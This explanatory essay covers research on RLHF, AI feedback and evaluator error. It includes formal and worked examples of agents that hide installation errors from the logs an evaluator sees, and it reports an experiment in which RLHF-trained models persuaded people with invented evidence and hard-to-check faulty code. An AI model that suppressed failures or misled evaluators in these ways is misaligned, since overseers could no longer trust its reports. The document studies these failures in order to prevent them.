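At $257, nine labels in ten were weak, but because they were so cheap they took only about half the money.

The flip arithmetic cannot produce this mixture. If weights simply add up, the whole budget should go to whichever label has more weight per dollar, whatever the budget's size. Ten labels with 70% accuracy have a combined weight of 1.6, so they would always be worth more than one perfect label. Mallen and Belrose explain the mixture by diminishing returns. Weak labels move the model in the right direction at first, but after enough of them, extra money is better spent elsewhere. Shared errors are probably part of the reason, because all the weak labels came from one small model and buying more of them repeats its mistakes.

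The balance also depended on the model being trained. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, 256 good labels brought out most of what a model with 70 billion parameters knew, but 1,024 did not reliably do so for the one with 8 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 92% after training on ten examples, the fewest OpenAI accepted. This suggests stronger models need fewer good labels, at least when they already know the subject and only have to learn what the question is.

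It is less clear whether that carries over to return functions. A capable model may well be able to detect a security hole in a piece of code, but it may not be able to predict how much its users mind one. Mallen and Belrose did not test open-ended answers or reinforcement learning, and their benchmarks were not reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has since treated the division of a budget as a statistical problem. In its setting, a developer can pay for correct labels or for human preferences between AI-generated ones, and the method learns from the data how to divide the money. The paper proves that the resulting estimates are asymptotically optimal, meaning the best possible as the amount of data grows. The theorem covers estimates of properties of the data, so it does not establish how good a policy the money would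 buy.

### Letting a model do the judging

A language model can compare two answers for about a cent. In the best-known early example, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained an assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. People wrote about ten principles instead of the tens of thousands of labels that RLHF typically uses.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly drawn principle, rewrote it, and repeated this several times. The developers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose from each pair the answer that better fitted a principle. The developers trained an ordinary reward model on those choices and on human labels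 for helpfulness, then used its scores for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmfulness labels. Part of the difference may come from a change in instructions. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the later ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The comparison still shows that a short list of principles could replace a large set of human harmfulness labels.

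More recent work often divides labelling between people and models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs for about nine months, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. They fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which guided the automatic selection of tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting set made almost no difference. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

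Human judgments can also go straight into the judge's prompt. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people annotate a pair of reference answers to each training prompt. They say which is better, mark leaks of sensitive information and missing content, and explain why. A model then uses these notes to compare new answers to the same prompt. Alternatively, a reward model trained on all the notes can judge answers without them.

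Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and machine-made preference data at equal cost. They priced human labels at $1.30 each, based on what one earlier project paid, and machine-made examples at $0.01 to $0.02. At $0.01, the flip arithmetic would favour machine labels that are 54% accurate over human labels that are 95% accurate. This absurd result shows how much the assumption of independent errors matters when labels are this cheap.

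In these experiments, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made most of their gains from the first few hundred dollars of machine-made data. Adding more helped little and sometimes made results worse. For example, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Human data had little effect at these budgets. At $13,000, it beat the best machine-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarisation.

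Mixing did not help, unlike in Mallen and Belrose's results. Banerjee and colleagues put both kinds of data into a single training run, whereas Mallen and Belrose used the good labels last. The mixtures were also tested at a budget of $13,000, far beyond the point where machine-made data stopped helping.

The experiment is more useful for deciding which whole dataset to buy than for comparing judges, because the two kinds of data contain different answers as well as different labels. The models also learned to imitate the preferred answers before they learned from comparisons. Another language model graded the results.

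### Sending only some items to people

If machine labels are mostly right, human effort is most useful on the wrong ones, but these are hard to find without checking every label.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which pairs people label. GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and the reward model is trained on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores favour the response GPT-4o labelled as better. A score strongly in favour of that response suggests an easy pair with a correct label. If the scores strongly favour the other response, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People start with the pairs ranked next to the reversed ones, where mistakes are common but the right answer is less obvious.

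The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the machine labels that seem most reliable. Each human label is repeated several times so that the machine labels do not outweigh the human ones. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested this on comparisons of assistant answers from the HH-RLHF dataset and comparisons of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference human preferences.

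| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, machine labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates are for policies trained on each set of labels against the model they started from, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Targeted labelling beat full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy human labels. But the accuracies look too high for ordinary human data. Banerjee and colleagues cite only 63% agreement between the people who labelled the original helpfulness comparisons, and no model can predict 90% of choices that people make so inconsistently. The reference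 labels were probably cleaner than that. People also get the difficult pairs, so labelling 6% of the pairs takes them more than 6% of the hours needed to label them all.

*Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues, also routes each comparison to a person or a model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on that work and ask whose preferences the human labels should capture. A small model predicts which answer a particular person would prefer, and three larger models predict the same thing. If the small model gives the first answer a probability of p and the larger ones average μ, the expected squared error of the small model's prediction is

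μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

With p at 90% and μ at 30%, this is 0.57, so the pair is a good candidate for a human label. When both are at 95%, it is only 0.05. The method then gives more weight to people whose preferences the small model predicts badly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

Human labels for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training on machine labels alone and training on all the true labels, while rival selection methods recovered 40% to 59%. The gap was small, and the advantage over the best rival was about half a percentage point or less in average prediction quality. The "people" in this experiment were invented personas with synthetic preferences. In a small follow-up, 13 human raters ranked the resulting answers about as highly on average as those of a model trained on all the true labels.

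Companies already use routing for simpler labelling work. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an online retail labelling system that sends easy items to a model for a direct answer and harder ones to a model that reasons first. People review the items on which both are likely to be unreliable. Some routers save money without involving people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes sending comparisons to a more expensive language model when a cheap reward model is uncertain about them.

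### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A policy trained with a machine judge learns the judge's errors. If the judge also has the same blind spots as the policy, it will approve the mistakes that most need correcting.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 models. They measured similarity by how much more often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong, than their accuracies would produce by chance. The judges then marked free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored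 higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

The same study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The usual advice to pick a judge from a different developer becomes less effective if all the best models fail on the same questions. The models in the study are now at least a generation old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Defenders of machine feedback can reply that it should be compared with human feedback, and that people also make shared errors. Banerjee and colleagues found that one popular human dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, left all three of their models worse than before training. They also had two people check the language model that graded their results. On helpfulness, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries,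 the model agreed with each person more often than they agreed with each other. The check covered only 50 comparisons per task, and both people co-wrote the paper. A judge can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still miss the same faults as the policy.

Having the judge label each pair many times removes most of the random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. In Banerjee and colleagues' training data, a model labelled each pair 32 times, and about nine in ten of those labels matched the majority for that pair.

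Human corrections clearly help with the errors that routing can find. When Xu and colleagues ran their method without human labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. Starting from a weaker machine labeller made almost no difference once people had labelled 10% of the data.

But routing relies on doubt or disagreement to find errors, so it can miss those that the models share and are confident about. If all four of Ding and colleagues' models are 95% sure of the same wrong answer, the pair scores 0.05 and probably never reaches a person. Checking a random sample of the confident labels would help find these errors. If 2% of the confident labels are wrong, 150 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one error, though the person checking still has to recognise it.

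## When evaluators misjudge what the system did

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an early case of mistaken feedback. Evaluators judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen, and the evaluators rewarded it. They knew what the robot was supposed to do, but they could not tell from the video how far its hand was from the object.

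### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such feedback. Leon Lang later wrote the paper on belief models with Forré. In the 2024 setting, the agent produces a trajectory ξ, but the evaluator sees only an observation O(ξ), such as a video or a log file. Several trajectories can produce the same observation. She therefore forms a belief B(ξ | o), which gives each trajectory a probability given the observation o, and scores the observation by its expected return:

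G_O(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) G(ξ)

The sum runs over all trajectories. When the evaluator compares two observations, she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_O in place of G. G is the true return function, so her values are correct and only her belief can be wrong. The theory allows that belief to be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one.

Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and treats her choices as if she had seen the whole trajectory, so it gives each trajectory the score of its observation. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations (each trajectory always looks the same), the learned return function is G_O(O(ξ)) plus a constant. Training then maximises the average believed return J_O(π) of a policy π, when it should maximise the average true return J(π). Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

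### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in two directions on a single trajectory. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ and an underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(ξ) = max(0, G_O(O(ξ)) − G(ξ))

E⁻(ξ) = max(0, G(ξ) − G_O(O(ξ)))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the trajectories that a policy π produces. The paper uses them to define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy π_ref:

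- π shows *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_O(π) > J_O(π_ref). The evaluator overrates it by more, and it looks better to her.
- π shows *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates it by less, but it is actually worse.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification is the less obvious problem of the two, since informing the evaluator is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going over last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

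The main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Let π* be a policy that is truly optimal but does not maximise believed return, and let π_O be one that maximises believed return but is not truly optimal. Then π_O must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The reason is a simple identity. Believed return is true return plus overestimation minus underestimation, so for every policy

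J_O(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The policy π_O has a higher J_O and a lower J than π*, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher. This means that either its Ē⁺ is higher or its Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_O is deceptive inflation, while a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The theorem does not apply if every policy that looks best is also best. It also assumes the evaluator's belief is fixed, whereas a real evaluator might revise hers after seeing many suspicious logs. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if she knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment, because her estimates are then right on average. They call this case unrealistic.

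### An installation with a missing log message

In the paper's first example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages turned off, and a failure hidden this way incurs an extra penalty, set to 1 point here.

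Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely scores the log at −2.

| After installing the drivers | True return J | Believed return J_O | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
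| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The best policy is to install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF selects the one that hides them, which is deceptive inflation. This happens even though the evaluator thinks a missing message has a 50% chance of meaning a hidden failure. At that probability, she scores a silent log at −2, while a visible failure has a return of −4, so RLHF still prefers hiding errors. She would have to think a hidden failure was more than 5/6 likely before the silent log scored below −4 and RLHF chose the best policy.

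The true loss is only half a point here, but it can be much larger with a more trusting evaluator. If her suspicion is 10%, RLHF selects the hiding policy for any extra penalty below 45 points. With a penalty of 40, the policy loses 20 points on average.

More suspicion can cause the opposite failure, overjustification. Suppose CUDA has a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure scores the silent log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors logged has a true and believed return of −2.5, so it looks better to the evaluator than stopping. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation even though it will probably fail, because the evaluator can see that no failure is hidden.

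No level of suspicion gives the right result in this case. If the system attempts the installation with errors hidden, a failure leaves the same silent log as stopping would, and a success is visible. Attempting it therefore looks better than stopping, however unlikely success is. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF cannot find the best policy when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

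In the second example, the log has no entry for the software package NumPy when it installs successfully, unless the agent accepts a small penalty to produce a detailed log. If the evaluator is 90% confident that a missing entry means success, RLHF selects a policy that never tries to install NumPy, which shows both failures. If she is only 10% confident, it selects the policy that produces the detailed log, which she would rather not read.

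The team also trained reward models on simulated evaluators with a 50% chance of success. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example and in all but four of the NumPy settings they tried.

### More labels make the wrong answer more precise

Suppose evaluators repeatedly compare a visible CUDA failure with a hidden one, in the version with a 50% chance of success. The hidden failure is 1 point worse, so evaluators who saw everything would prefer it 27% of the time. Evaluators who see only the logs believe it is 2 points better, so they prefer it 88% of the time.

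As in the example of the photograph of the clean floor, more labels do not remove this bias. The estimated difference converges to 2 points, but the true difference is −1.

Active selection is unlikely to reveal the mistake either, since reward models trained on these choices would all score the hidden failure higher.

Training can also make such errors more common. An evaluator might correctly judge nearly all the behaviour of an untrained policy, because its failures rarely look like successes. Optimisation then favours the trajectories she overrates, so her accuracy before training may be a poor guide to her accuracy afterwards.

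### Evaluators became less accurate after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. In the other, they wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared evaluators' verdicts on the outputs of models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

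For the questions, the team trained two models, each with a different reward model. One was a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and the other was fitted to human judgments of similar arguments.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
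| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so its result doesn't come from the trained models attempting different problems.

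The evaluators put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates still rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

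In the programming experiment, part of this result was built into the reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a handful of simple tests, and this reward matched human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). But it also rewarded programs that passed the simple tests and failed harder ones. The question-answering results are better evidence about ordinary RLHF, because both reward models used there learned from human judgments.

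As a check, the team also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

All the models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current systems. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger. It also didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit.

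The evaluators could see the passage or run the program, so nothing was strictly hidden from them. Lang and colleagues' framework can still describe the evaluators' errors if we define the observation as the part they had time to read and test.

### What evaluators expect of the agent

Evaluators can also disagree about a trajectory they have all seen in full. Suppose a car drives quickly along the edge of a cliff and arrives safely. An evaluator who believes the car will always drive this well may prefer that route to a longer one inland, while one who expects it to slip occasionally will prefer the inland route.

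*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) builds this into a model of human choice. In this model, the evaluator imagines how well the agent will behave after training and judges each action by how good it would be for an agent like that.

In the 2025 preprint's study, 259 people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

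People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the paper calls small. It means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious than to be the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study does not show which video affected people's choices.

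The researchers also filtered the data heavily. Only 146 participants passed the quality checks. The researchers randomly dropped eight of them to leave 46 in each group, and analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study is reasonable evidence that expectations affect preferences, but the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary labelling work.

A simulation in the same preprint tested whether wrong expectations hurt the trained policy. An agent crossed a small grid with cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves were random. The simulated evaluator's assumption about that share could be wrong. When half the moves were random, training with an evaluator who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one who assumed perfect control. The correct assumption gave the best average at three of the four noise levels. At the remaining level,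 where 10% of moves were random, it gave an average of 1.5, compared with 3.1 for assuming perfect control.

### Giving evaluators a better view

The most direct remedy is to change what evaluators see. For the robot hand, OpenAI added thick white lines to the video as visual cues. In the CUDA example, a log that always records errors would remove the problem, because a lack of output could then only mean that the agent had stopped.

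Giving evaluators the information they lack works when someone knows what is missing and can show it quickly. A complete record of a long task is of little use to an evaluator who has three minutes to read it.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling evaluators about the agent's known limitations or regularly showing them how the current policy behaves. The driving study suggests that short videos can shift expectations, but it did not test whether the shift made expectations more accurate or improved a trained policy.

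Another option is to ask for the judgment later, once evaluators know the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise customers on what to buy. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by claiming that a product has a feature it lacks.

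Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. The chatbot gives advice, and a real or simulated customer decides whether to buy.
2. A world model, which here is a language model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then gives feedback.
4. Ordinary preference training uses that feedback.

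Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as its simulations do not depend on the chatbot's claims. An exaggerated claim then cannot improve the simulated outcome. A consistent mistake in the simulation would still bias the feedback, but the chatbot's claims could not make the mistake worse.

A language model with 70 billion parameters simulated both the customers and the evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, each with a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the service right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

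| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, but their first ratings were almost the same as those of the second chatbot's customers.

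The result is encouraging, but shopping is an easy case because each product either met the requirement or did not, and the answer was available at once. A security hole in a program may have no visible consequences for years, so an evaluator who checks the outcome after a week would still approve the program. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

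Even in hindsight, people who bought nothing could not find out whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, because they received no further information. A language model gave all the training feedback, so the study tests how people respond to the finished chatbots, but not whether human feedback given in hindsight would train them equally well.

When giving evaluators a better view is impossible or too expensive, the learning algorithm can try to correct for their beliefs instead. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their installation examples, giving the algorithm the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The corrected algorithm chose the best policy in three, although the team attributed one of those successes to luck.

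The remaining failure was the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the evaluator's choices depend only on an average of the two returns. The algorithm can fit every choice and still put far too high a value on succeeding with errors hidden. Even knowing her beliefs exactly is not enough to identify the right return function, and real evaluators do not hold a probability for every state of a computer. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about.

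## Modelling what the evaluator believes

A code reviewer may give a program a good rating because she missed a security hole in it. Ordinary RLHF treats the rating as a judgment of the actual program, so the reward model learns that she does not mind such holes. Lang and Forré propose treating it as a judgment of the program she believed she was reading. The rating is then evidence of how much she values working code, but not of how she feels about security holes.

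### The parts of a belief model

To interpret ratings this way, a developer needs a description of what the evaluator believed about each thing she judged. The description starts from the theory of weighted features, in which the true return of a trajectory is

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

where R lists her feature weights. The function λ, which gives the true strength of every feature in a trajectory, is called the *ontology*. The evaluator does not see these strengths. She sees an observation o, and the *feature belief function* ε gives the strength that she believes each feature has. Her score for the observation is

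G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

Both formulas contain the same R, so the evaluator's values are the same whether she is right or wrong about the facts, and all her mistakes are in ε. A feature's strength can be a matter of degree, so if she thinks there is a 30% chance that a program contains a security hole, the believed strength of that feature is 0.3.

The last ingredient is V, the space of *admissible weights*, meaning those the developer considers possible before seeing any feedback. V can contain every weight vector or only some of them, as in the children's-story example, where an assumption tied the weight on scariness to the weight on moral lessons.

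The feature list, λ, ε and V together make up a belief model. R is not part of it, because R is what the feedback is supposed to reveal. Learning then takes two steps:

1. Find weights R̂ in V for which ⟨ε(o), R̂⟩ matches the evaluator's ratings. If she makes comparisons, use the Bradley–Terry formula with these scores.
2. Score each trajectory by ⟨λ(ξ), R̂⟩ and train the policy on that score.

The first step uses the features the evaluator believed were present, and the second uses the features that are actually present. Ordinary RLHF does not distinguish between the two.

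### Why features replace trajectories

The 2024 theory by Lang and colleagues described an evaluator's beliefs as probabilities B(ξ | o) over whole trajectories ξ, given her observations o. An agent that chooses among ten actions 100 times has 10¹⁰⁰ possible trajectories, and no evaluator holds a probability for each. An evaluator may not even be able to imagine what the system did. But a code reviewer can usually say whether she thinks the code is valid, and how sure she is, even though she could never list the programs compatible with what she has read.

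The older description fits into the newer one. If an evaluator does have probabilities over trajectories, her believed feature strengths are the averages

ε(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) λ(ξ)

and ⟨ε(o), R⟩ then equals Σ B(ξ | o) G(ξ), which is the observation return from the 2024 paper. The reverse does not hold. A reviewer may believe in a combination of features that no possible program has, such as great simplicity together with full support for every old file format. No probability distribution over real trajectories would reproduce that belief, but a feature vector can.

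Features also keep the number of unknowns small, but the return function then depends only on the listed features. A harm that none of them captures does not change G, even if the evaluator would be horrified to learn of it.

### A reviewer who misses a vulnerability

Lang and Forré illustrate the method with an evaluator who rates blocks of code. The version here uses illustrative numbers. The evaluator's true weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 2 for validity, meaning the code does what someone asked for. The table lists feature strengths in that order.

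| Block | True features | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 |
| o₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| o₃ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| o₄ | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| o₅ | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 |

Blocks o₁ and o₅ both contain a vulnerability. The reviewer notices the one in o₁ but misses the one in o₅, so she rates o₅ as if it were merely valid, although its true return is −3.

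Suppose first that the developer has only the ratings of o₂ to o₅. Block o₄ gives a weight of 2 for validity, o₃ then gives 1 for simplicity, and o₂ gives −2 for a syntax error. A developer who assumes that the reviewer saw everything reads the rating of o₅ as R₁ + 2 = 2 and concludes that R₁, the weight on vulnerabilities, is 0. These weights match all four ratings, so the developer can't detect the error from the fit. A policy trained on them would choose a simple, valid, vulnerable program (learned return 3) over a safe, valid, complicated one (learned return 2), even though the vulnerable program's true return is −2.

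With the belief model, the rating of o₅ becomes the equation R₄ = 2, which o₄ already gave. R₁ appears in none of the equations, so this weight stays undetermined. To determine it, the developer needs to ask about a block with a vulnerability that the reviewer will notice.

Block o₁ is such a block. The belief model turns its rating into the equation R₁ + 2 = −3, which gives the correct weight of −5. A fit to the true features now cannot match every rating, since o₁ and o₅ have identical features but ratings of −3 and 2. A least-squares fit predicts the average of the two ratings, −0.5, for both blocks, which makes the weight on vulnerabilities −2.5.

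Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because the least-squares weight converges to −5q, where q is the share of vulnerabilities the reviewer notices in otherwise similar blocks. If she notices fewer than one in five, the policy again prefers the simple vulnerable program to the safe complicated one.

In principle, comparisons would also reveal the weight. The reviewer believes o₁ and o₅ differ only in the vulnerability, so their scores differ by 5 and the reviewer picks o₅ 99.3% of the time. Estimating a weight from such lopsided pairs takes many labels, so it is easier to estimate the weight of a severe flaw by comparing it with something else the evaluator strongly dislikes.

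### Ambiguity

Lang and Forré derive a general expression for what the feedback does not determine. This is useful in larger problems, where nobody can spot the undetermined weights by looking at a table. They treat the two scoring formulas as linear maps. Λ takes a weight vector R to the return function with values ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩, and E takes R to the observation return function with values ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

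Suppose the evaluator's ratings are known for every observation and without noise. Let R be her true weights and R′ another admissible vector that produces the same ratings, so E(R′) = E(R). Because E is linear, the difference N = R′ − R satisfies E(N) = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such vectors the kernel of E, written ker E. If V is a linear space, N also belongs to V. The two return functions differ by Λ(R′) − Λ(R) = Λ(N). Conversely, adding any vector N from both ker E and V to the true weights leaves every rating unchanged. The possible differences between return functions that fit the feedback are therefore exactly

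Λ(ker E ∩ V)

This set is the *ambiguity*. It contains the changes in true returns caused by admissible weight changes that cannot be detected from the evaluator's ratings. With blocks o₂ to o₅, the undetectable weight changes are the vectors (t, 0, 0, 0) for any number t. Each adds t to the return of every block with a vulnerability and does not change the return of other blocks.

Some undetectable changes do no harm. If vulnerability and use of an outdated library are both features, and every vulnerable program also uses an outdated library, it may be impossible to tell how much of the reviewer's dislike is due to each. But as long as the two always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the return, so the ambiguity can still be zero.

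### When the feedback settles the return function

A belief model is *complete* if its ambiguity contains nothing but zero, so that perfect feedback fixes the return function. Lang and Forré prove a sufficient condition. The model is complete if the believed feature vectors span the true ones, meaning that for every trajectory one can write λ(ξ) as a weighted sum of vectors ε(o):

λ(ξ) = c₁ε(o₁) + c₂ε(o₂) + …

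If a change N leaves every rating the same, then ⟨ε(o), N⟩ = 0 for every observation o. By the sum above, ⟨λ(ξ), N⟩ = 0 for every ξ, so N does not change any true return.

The condition can hold even if the evaluator is wrong about every trajectory, as long as her believed feature vectors vary in enough directions. In the example, the reviewer misses the vulnerability in o₅, but this does no harm because she spots one in o₁. If she never recognised a vulnerability in any program, no believed vector would have a nonzero entry for vulnerabilities, and no amount of feedback on code would reveal how much she minds them.

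Assumptions about the evaluator's values can replace missing observations. If the developer knows that reviewers mind a vulnerability 2.5 times as much as a syntax error, V contains only weight vectors with R₁ = 2.5R₂. The developer can then infer R₁ = −5 from blocks o₂ to o₅, without o₁, even though the believed vectors do not span the true ones. When V contains every weight vector, the spanning condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

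A model can be complete without accurately describing the evaluator, in which case even perfect feedback may determine the wrong return function. If the reviewer were only half sure about the vulnerability in o₁, she would rate the block 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. A developer who assumed she was certain would infer a weight of −2.5 and could not detect the mistake from the five ratings.

### The missing log message again

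The CUDA example makes a harder test, since there the 2024 algorithm failed even though it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The following calculation is an illustration with the same numbers as before. Let the features be drivers installed, CUDA working, CUDA failed and failure hidden, with weights of 1, 10, −5 and −1. The evaluator can see three kinds of log:

| Log | Believed features | Score |
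|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 11 |
| Error message | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −4 |
| No mention of CUDA | (1, 0, ½, ½) | −2 |

The earlier algorithm could overvalue a success with error messages turned off. Here a success has the same features whether error messages are on or off, so it must have the same return. This removes the problem by assuming that the evaluator does not care whether error messages are turned off when there are none to show.

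Three scores still cannot determine four weights, because adding t to the first weight and subtracting t from the other three changes none of the scores. But it raises the return for stopping after the drivers by t and lowers the return for a hidden failure by t. With a 50% chance of success, the developer still gets the best policy if t is between −1 and 2.5. Below −1 she gets a policy that hides errors, and above 2.5 she gets one that never tries to install CUDA.

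One more log would settle the matter if it came from a machine on which the agent cannot turn off error messages and the evaluator knew this. She would then take the absence of error messages to mean that the agent stopped, so the believed vector would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model would be complete.

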